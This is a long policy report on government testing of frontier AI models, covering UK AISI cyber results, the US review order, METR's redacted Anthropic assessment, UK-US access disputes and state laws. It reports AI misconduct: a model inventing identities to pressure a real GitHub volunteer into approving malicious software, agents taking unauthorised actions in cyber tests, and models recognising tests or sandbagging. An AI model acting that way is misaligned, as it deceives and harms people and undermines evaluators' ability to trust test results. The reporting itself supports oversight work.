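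GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress had surprised AISI. AISI also saw the two models do something new when they "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research", as quoted in CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

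A test that one generation of models always fails and the next always passes is no longer a good measure, because it can't show how far the two newer models exceed its requirements or which of them is better. AISI had no "Zero Energy" results for other developers' models when it published, though it expects to test some, so its results don't show that OpenAI's models are the most dangerous.

OpenAI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result does not show what customers can do. The same models would have been much less helpful to them. However, safeguards can fail, as AISI has found in its own work on jailbreaks. Open-weight models were also only four to eight months behind the best closed ones at the end of 2025, according to outside estimates in AISI's trends report. If that gap has held, people could be downloading models with similar skills in 2027.

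The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences immediately. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about two weeks before AISI published. AISI may have given OpenAI its findings earlier, but outsiders could use them only to prepare for a model already on sale.

### The American review

The American system began with an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting AI executives to see Trump sign it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The release of Mythos partly inspired the earlier draft (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

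The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified way of measuring AI models' skill at cyber operations. The NSA does electronic spying and protects government communications, while CISA helps to defend civilian networks. The three agencies also set the level of skill at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. The NSA runs the benchmarks. CAISI, the civilian testing body, isn't one of the three agencies.

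A developer with a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The government also wants to work with the company to choose trusted partners, who would get the model early and use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. This is probably the most practical part of the order, because if a new model can find weaknesses in a power station's software, the operator would want to find them before anyone else has the model.

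The government can't stop the release at the end of the 30 days. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. The order may still affect how companies behave. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, and suggested that the framework could become a basis for stronger federal oversight. Companies often prepare in this way for a voluntary process that they expect to become compulsory.

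According to the law firms' summaries, the definition of a covered model depends only on cyber skills. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping people make biological weapons might therefore fall below the threshold and never enter the review. The agencies may have widened the tests when they wrote the detailed framework, but outsiders can't easily find out.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. The White House keeps the benchmarks and thresholds classified. The framework document isn't classified, but the White House declined to release it or to say when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models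 remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026). There is no clear sign that the White House has published it since, but its status in early December is uncertain.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous tasks might help an attacker. AISI withholds some of its tasks for similar reasons. But these reasons don't justify keeping the procedure secret too, because publishing how long a review lasts, who takes part and what happens afterwards would not help an attacker.

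The secrecy also favours some companies over others. A coalition from the left and right called for publication in September. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer can't plan for a review whose terms only its larger competitors have read. Excluding open-source developers is also strange, since their models need early testing most.

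### How the two systems compare

| | AISI | US review |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Agreements with individual companies | Voluntary sharing under an executive order |
| Subjects | Cyber, biology and chemistry, safeguards, loss of control | Cyber skills decide which models it covers |
| Time | No fixed period in Beaumont's account | Up to 30 days before wider release |
| Secrecy | Publishes many results, withholds high-risk tasks | Classified benchmarks and thresholds, with the framework unpublished in September |
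| After a bad result | Tells the company and ministers, but can't block release | Can prepare trusted partners, but can't block release |

The United States has an advantage in access because its government is both the home government and a large customer of most of the developers. The NSA also knows things about real cyberattacks that AISI's staff may not. A 30-day window should be long enough for most automated tests, though it would be tight for a study with human volunteers.

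AISI's advantage is that outsiders can judge its work. Anyone can read that the range "The Last Ones" had no defenders, argue that this made it too easy, and check whether the next range was harder. Nobody without a security clearance can judge the American threshold this way. If the agencies set it too high, a dangerous model could go on sale without a review, and the public could not know about the mistake.

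Neither system attaches consequences to a bad test result, so a company that learned its model could take over a defended network would be free to release it the next day. Good safeguards would make this less alarming, and most developers would presumably want to fix a serious flaw. But the decision belongs to the company, which may be racing a competitor.

### When a developer declines

Voluntary testing works only if developers take part. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers, including OpenAI and Meta, had yet to let the British institute test their models before release, even though the companies had reached an understanding about testing five months earlier at Bletchley. One practical objection at the time was that a company could spend months going from one government to the next if every country wanted to run its own tests.

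It's a reasonable objection to twenty separate tests, but not to one or two good ones. Access improved later in 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic both gave AISI models before release, but became uncertain again in 2026. The transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records Byrne telling ministers in July that the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models. The September refusals came amid a request from the White House. OpenAI was cooperating again, at least in part, by 1 December, since AISI had tested the two Astra models with their safeguards off, which required OpenAI's agreement.

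Defenders of the voluntary approach can argue that a company acting under legal compulsion might hand over only the minimum, while AISI needs special versions of models, technical help and sometimes a conversation with the engineers. But the developers most likely to cooperate are also the ones that take safety most seriously, so a voluntary system may miss the models that most need testing. A statutory right of access would deal with refusals, at least by companies within reach of British law.

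### The redacted evidence at Anthropic

A tester given access still depends on what the company shows it and allows it to publish. Byrne raised this with Burnham on 30 November, saying that Anthropic had "recently redacted a lot of the evidence published by an evaluator" about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the industry thought governments had to intervene, but he didn't address the redactions.

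Byrne slightly misdescribed the work. The evaluator was METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, and it was studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirmed Byrne's main point. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for reaching them. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

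METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

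Part of the basis for METR's judgement is public. Its analysis of benchmark scores gave a figure of 1.9, but other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR could not describe some of the evidence that might have narrowed this range, such as estimates of progress in Anthropic's algorithms and details of what was slowing the company's researchers down. The public therefore has to take METR's judgement largely on trust, which METR acknowledged was not ideal.

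Anthropic had explained its general position three weeks earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Its solution was to give evaluators "employee-like access" and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

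This is a serious argument. If Anthropic has found a faster way to train models, publishing it would help every competitor do the same, and faster progress is what worries AISI. But Anthropic alone decided what was too sensitive to publish, and it has a commercial interest in how the results look. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Without that right, readers might not have known that anything was missing.

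Earlier reviews went more smoothly, but METR saw less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, wrote that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. However, they had worked only from the company's internal risk report. A review without redactions isn't necessarily more open, because a company has little to remove when the evaluator has seen little secret information.

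Deep access also let METR catch a difference between Anthropic's public statement and the private version, which ordinary readers could not see. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

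For someone designing a guardrail, evidence the evaluator never sees is a bigger problem than evidence it sees but can't publish. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, so METR could form no view on that question. A government tester could in principle read the secret evidence and brief ministers privately, which would solve much of the publication problem. But it would be no better able to demand a check that the company had cancelled.

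Evaluators also rely on companies for future access, and METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access. Burnham has suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are a useful trial of that idea. An agreement on embedded experts would need to settle beforehand what they can see, and should let someone other than the company decide disputes about what they can publish.

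### Models that recognise a test

Even testers with full access have to account for models suspecting that they are being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra usually did in AISI's runs. METR raised similar concerns about Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*.

This weakens some tests far more than others. A model can't fake a skill it lacks, so Astra must have had the skill to solve "Zero Energy" in every run, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A failed run is harder to interpret, because the model might lack the skill, be hiding it (sandbagging), or not have been given enough time. In April, Mythos was still improving when it reached AISI's limit on how much text it could process, and AISI accepts that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

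A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, and this affects tests of behaviour most. AISI has been developing methods to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Developers can also look for bad behaviour in records of ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test. Neither method can yet prove that a model is safe, but both can identify some unsafe models.

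Testers can also make the test more realistic, but a convincing simulation may need real websites, software and people, so the model's mistakes can harm real people. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had invented identities during an AISI test and used them to pressure a real volunteer on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into approving malicious software. AISI said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

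## Sharing early access between Washington and London

AISI and the American agencies want to test many of the same models. The US government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). AISI has its own arrangements with all of these companies except xAI.

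The British and American governments can agree on testing methods so that their institutes' scores are comparable. They can also test models together, lend each other staff and share findings. If a British tester discovers a jailbreak, an American agency can use that knowledge the next day. But all of this depends on each government tolerating the other's access to the companies. If American officials ask a developer not to send a model to the UK's AISI, shared methods are of little use to the institute.

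Methods are the easiest thing to share. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use it (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). A dispute between the two governments wouldn't stop an American evaluator from using it. Access is much easier to interrupt, as the White House showed in September 2026.

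### The partnership of April 2024

On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes. It took effect immediately, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. In a statement to MPs, published as UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), Donelan said the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, collaborate on research, run at least one joint test, explore exchanges of staff, and share information across their work.

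The joint test was to be on a "publicly accessible model", so the governments had not promised each other anything about unreleased ones. The institutes would share information only as far as national laws and contracts allowed. AISI receives models under agreements with companies, and a confidentiality clause in one of those agreements could stop it from telling its American partner what it had found.

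The institutes soon went further. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The tests happened because both governments and both companies were willing, though nothing on Donelan's list required them.

Governments generally use a memorandum of understanding to record their intentions without creating legal duties, and Donelan described the joint activities as things "we intend" to do. Neither institute could have sued the other for ending the cooperation.

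The partnership appears to still be in place, since neither government has announced its end, but its purpose has shifted. In September 2025, the White House wrote in *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) that the new technology agreement "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The new focus was on standards and metrology (the science of measurement), along with understanding the most advanced models and exchanging staff.

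### The technology agreement of September 2025

The two governments signed that agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal, on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the British prime minister's country house. The full text, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, covers nuclear reactors, quantum computers and 6G as well as AI, and the item on AISI and CAISI is the last one listed under AI. The governments gave the two institutes "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation".

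This text doesn't cover pre-release access either, so an American official who asked a company to keep a new model from AISI would not be breaching either agreement, even if both were binding. The governments wrote in the 2025 agreement that it creates no legally binding obligations, and it commits neither of them to spend anything.

The agreement becomes operative only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. As a result, cooperation on measuring AI models came to depend on trade talks about tariffs and food.

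Washington invoked the condition within three months. In December 2025 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Britain had to make "substantial progress" on trade before work could resume, according to News Central's *UK Seeks Talks After US Halts Tech Deal*. ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* reported that British officials confirmed the pause and linked it to American concerns about digital regulation and food standards. ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* mentions two British measures, the Digital Services Tax, a 2 percent levy on large technology companies that raises about £800 million a year, and the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from harmful content.

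A government that wants to leave the technology agreement must give written notice, and if the two governments can't agree on an end date, the agreement ends 180 days later. The notice period didn't protect Britain in December, because the United States stopped the work without withdrawing from the agreement.

According to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026), the agreement had only partly revived by late October 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in February that talks had restarted, but the arguments over the tax and online safety were still unresolved. The United States has since threatened 100 percent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. Burnham's government said in August that it was willing to discuss the British tax, but there has been no clear sign of a settlement since.

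One useful protection in the 2025 text is that it is not meant to alter existing agreements between the two countries. The pause therefore left the 2024 partnership formally unchanged. The institutes can keep exchanging methods and staff while trade negotiators disagree over food trade, provided their governments let them.

Cooperation on military AI has been easier. On 22 September 2026, Burnham announced a partnership between the two countries' defence AI teams to speed up the deployment of AI and autonomous systems (Koopman, 2026, *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal*). The partnership covers military uses of AI, so it does not give AISI access to new commercial models. Two days later, the press reported that the White House had asked American companies to withhold such models from AISI.

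### American control over access before September

Since June, American officials had been influencing who could use the newest models. That month the Commerce Department put temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

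The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes a memo in which Altman told employees that OpenAI would cooperate, but that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. The June executive order had promised companies a voluntary review of up to 30 days, but *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said no such framework existed yet. By July the administration was dictating which companies could have the new models, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

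This background explains why developers find it hard to refuse a request from the White House. The United States had recently shown that it could cut off a company's foreign customers, whereas Britain can offer a company good testers or embarrass it.

AISI nevertheless kept some of its access over the summer. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI could test Mythos 5 even while Anthropic could offer the model only to selected American organisations. Until September, Washington seems to have tolerated British testing of a model that it would not let most foreigners use.

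### The September request

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that they are one model with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

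AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before the launch. According to The Next Web, the *Financial Times* reported this about a week later and called it the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before release. The newspaper also reported that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to expand access.

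Despite the restriction, AISI could have used the underlying model after the launch like any other customer, because Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 for general use. But the safeguards would have made it harder to measure what the model could do. AISI also lost the chance to influence those safeguards. Ticong recalls that in 2025 Anthropic gave government testers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and early versions of its safeguards, and changed its safeguards in response to their findings.

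The British government's public response was mild. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and that the previous week it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of release. Privately, officials told the *Financial Times* that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

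On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham and Trump met at the United Nations in New York the same day. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD).

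A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The second was "because they're American companies". The official added that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

That last claim is hard to assess. AISI had tested both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra early, which would fit a policy of American testing first if American agencies had already finished testing those models, but nobody has said publicly whether they had. The policy may also have been newer, or less consistent, than the official implied.

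Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request, though Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's response is less clear. It declined to comment to Bloomberg, and no public statement establishes whether it held anything back. Kelly reported that AISI would not get the two companies' new models, but Mythos 5.1 is the only one whose absence has been acknowledged by a named British official, AISI's director Henry de Zoete.

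### What the evidence supports

De Zoete's acknowledgement, the Cabinet Office's statement and Anthropic's announcement, all on the record, together establish that AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1 and that Anthropic was coordinating with the US government about who could have it.

Reports of the request come from unnamed sources. Politico relied on a person familiar with the matter and the senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which carried a Reuters story. An unnamed British official then confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Because people in both governments have described the same request, it almost certainly happened. But neither the White House nor the companies have published its wording, so outsiders can't tell when the White House made it, how long AISI was supposed to wait,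 or whether the companies could have refused without consequences.

The link between the request and Mythos 5.1 is even weaker. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. But Anthropic had already released the model without British testing on 1 September. An earlier request or a policy that Anthropic already knew about could explain this, but the public dates don't show whether either did.

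Anthropic's decision may instead have been a response to problems in AISI's cyber tests, rather than a matter of nationality. In August AISI reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 cyber test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, including those that used invented identities on GitHub. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards. According to Ticong, Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. It might well have held back its next model from the testers involved while it made these changes. Anthropic has never explained the decision, and American organisations reportedly had access, which counts against this explanation, though they may have been running different tests.

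### The reversal in October

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters before publication. Butcher's summary of the *Telegraph* report adds that Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes and that the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

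Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained its access after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports of 24 September and 11 October. The interruption may have been longer, because AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, 40 days before the reversal became public.

The reversal removed an American objection but did not give AISI a right to any model. No published agreement sets out when the White House may object again, and it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. OpenAI was cooperating again by 1 December, when AISI published its "Zero Energy" results.

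People outside government drew different lessons from the events of September. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the Mythos 5.1 report "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of testing institutes could look to Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's online speech rules. Disagreement over those rules is also one of the things holding up the technology agreement, but there's no evidence that it led to the request.

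McBride's prediction looked weaker in October than in September, but the reversal depended on one minister successfully lobbying one administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted, and that seems right.

### Illustration: 44 days or 30

The order of the tests can determine whether the second country gets any useful time with a model. Suppose a developer gives a new model to American agencies on day 0, the agencies use the full 30 days that the voluntary American review allows, and AISI needs 14 days for its tests. These numbers are illustrative, because AISI has no fixed testing period and an American review could finish early.

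If AISI has to wait for the Americans to finish their 30-day review, its own 14-day review ends on day 44. If both start on day 0, testing ends on day 30.

Suppose the company releases the model on day 30. Under the first arrangement, AISI begins its work that day, so any problems it finds are already in a model that customers are using. Under the second, AISI reports on day 14, which leaves the developer 16 days to fix the safeguards before release.

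The company could avoid the problem by waiting until day 44, but that would give its competitors an extra fortnight. A compromise would be to let the Americans start first. If AISI started on day 10, it would finish on day 24, leaving six days for repairs. If it started after day 16, it could not finish before release.

Real schedules are tighter than this one, because developers change their models during testing. In April 2026 AISI could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before the company released it, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own external testing had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks it had verified, but AISI could not check this. The release came months before anyone reported an American request to wait. Six days may not be enough to make repairs and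 test them.

### Three ways to arrange the tests

The two governments could also put their testers in one team, which would examine the model once for both of them.

| | US first | Both at once | Joint team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Fewest people see the model early, and US agencies can fix their systems first | Two teams need protected access from the start | One protected setup, but staff need clearance from both governments |
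| Speed in the illustration | 44 days | 30 days | About 30 days if the team keeps to the US timetable |
| Duplication | High, unless Washington passes on its results | High, unless the institutes divide the work | Low |
| Independence | Britain reaches its own conclusions, but Washington decides when it can start | Each government reaches its own conclusions in time to act | Both governments share the same methods and mistakes |

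Duplicate testing wastes the company's time, because its engineers have to answer similar questions twice and provide special versions of the model to two teams. But repeating a test can also expose a mistake. If a bad scaffold leads American testers to conclude that a model is poor at hacking, a British team with a better scaffold could discover the error. A joint team would have only one result and nothing to compare it with.

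A joint team is more realistic in cybersecurity than elsewhere. The NSA and GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, have shared secrets for decades, so cleared British staff could plausibly work with classified American benchmarks. But they might be unable to tell their colleagues at AISI, let alone MPs, what they learn. Britain would then take part in the team's work but lose much of what makes AISI useful to people outside government.

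Letting American agencies test first is the simplest arrangement to enforce, and it need not shut Britain out. If they finished in ten days and shared their results, AISI could skip some tests and still report before release. But the reported request came with no known deadline, and without one, a slow American review or a trade dispute could leave Britain no time for its own tests.

### What each government is protecting

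Washington has a real security interest in getting access first. Officials would want to fix the weaknesses a new model finds in American systems before more people can use it. Each additional tester increases the risk that those findings leak. The model itself could also be stolen. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the *Guardian* that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversary country from stealing their models. Irving was talking about the companies' own defences, but an American official could reasonably conclude that fewer people should have early access.

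The incidents in AISI's August tests strengthen this case somewhat. The setup did not resemble commercial use, but AISI reported that an American model tried to tamper with a real project during a British government test. American officials could fairly ask for better containment before the next test.

None of this seems to require Britain to wait for weeks. AISI can test a closed model on the developer's servers without receiving the weights, so it needn't create another copy that could be stolen. British and American organisations also run much of the same software. A flaw in a widely used operating system can put hospitals in both countries at risk, and the manufacturer's repair will protect both. The American argument is strongest for systems that only the US government uses, where a short head start would help.

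The British government needs to know about these models because British hospitals, banks and households use American AI, and ministers will have to deal with the consequences if a model helps somebody attack them. The result of the US review would not tell ministers enough, because the review covers fewer dangers than AISI's tests and its thresholds are classified. Ministers who relied on it might not know what a model had to do to pass.

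Independent British tests are useful to Americans too. AISI found misbehavior by Mythos 5 in August, and Anthropic tightened its controls afterwards. If Brundage is right that AISI has more capacity than CAISI, the White House's request kept new models from the larger of the two civilian testing teams while American officials were worried about what those models could do.

The two interests conflict less than the September request implied. Washington's stated reason applied mainly to hacking, so it gives little reason to delay British tests on biology. Developers seem able to separate the two, since Anthropic already relaxes Mythos 5.1's biological safeguards through one programme for vetted users and planned to relax its cyber safeguards through another. On day 0, a developer could give AISI a version with the cyber safeguards still on, so that AISI could begin its biological tests, and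 then unlock the cyber capabilities after an American head start of perhaps ten days. Washington would have to accept some risk, because safeguards can fail. But AISI's slowest tests, which involve human volunteers and laboratories, would no longer have to wait for the NSA.

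## Writing binding rules in the United States

American officials have mostly relied on voluntary cooperation from frontier developers, but several public bodies can impose binding rules. Congress can pass a law that applies in every state. State legislatures can regulate companies that do business in their state. Federal agencies can apply laws that long predate frontier AI. Courts can order a company to pay damages or change a product, usually after the product has harmed someone.

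By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring frontier developers to test their models or publish safety plans. California, New York and Illinois had passed such laws, and the Trump administration had spent a year trying to stop states from writing them. The federal government has some binding powers, such as the export restrictions it placed on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. But Congress designed export law to keep technology away from foreigners, so it is poorly suited to making a company test a model it sells in the United States.

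### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A year before signing it, he vetoed a tougher bill.

The law covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every such company must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, describing the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and it can't silence employees who have reasonable cause to think the company is endangering the public.

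Companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates, must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect model weights and decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A catastrophic risk here means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

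These larger companies must also summarize for the state any catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement matters for recursive self-improvement because a developer could automate much of its research with a model it never releases. The public won't see those summaries, because *SB 53* exempts them from California's public records law, along with incident and whistleblower reports.

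SB 53 lets each company choose its own safety plan and makes that plan enforceable. A large developer in California that published its framework months late, as xAI did under the Seoul commitments, would now be breaking the law. Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a harder case. SB 53 requires the transparency report by the time of release, but giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as a release. Google could still argue that an "experimental" version falls under that exception, but a court could now decide.

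This approach is weak because a company can write itself an easy plan. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the group had nevertheless accused OpenAI of failing to meet that minimum with GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if OpenAI's own rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before releasing the model. The California attorney general's office would say only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

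Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on data centres, and an official finding that the company had lied about safety would probably hurt it more. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it.

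SB 53 was still in force in December 2026, and California does not appear to have fined anyone under it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) defends the law as a way to gather evidence. It argues that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting leaves society exposed. SB 53 therefore makes companies disclose what they know and gives officials some means of checking it. Ziosi, Singer and their colleagues, some of whom have since moved to Anthropic and to California's emergency office, still think the state needs better evaluators, fuller information about serious incidents and an answer to recursive self-improvement.

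Newsom seems to agree that SB 53 is too weak. In September he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) lists the resulting recommendations, released on 18 November: baseline standards written by the state instead of the companies, independent testing during training as well as before release, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement.

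None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

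### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

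Hochul signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that it closely tracks SB 53 but differs in a few important ways. The most important difference is probably that New York has given its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, broad authority to write and enforce rules, while California's emergency office mainly receives reports. The New York department can therefore clarify a vague duty without going back to the legislature.

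| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10²⁶ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model |
| Public bodies | Emergency office receives reports, attorney general sues | Financial regulator writes rules and oversees developers, attorney general sues |
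| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Position in December 2026 | Binding | Enacted but not yet binding |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that RAISE applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. A San Francisco company can therefore avoid the law only by keeping its models out of New York, which would mean giving up Wall Street's business.

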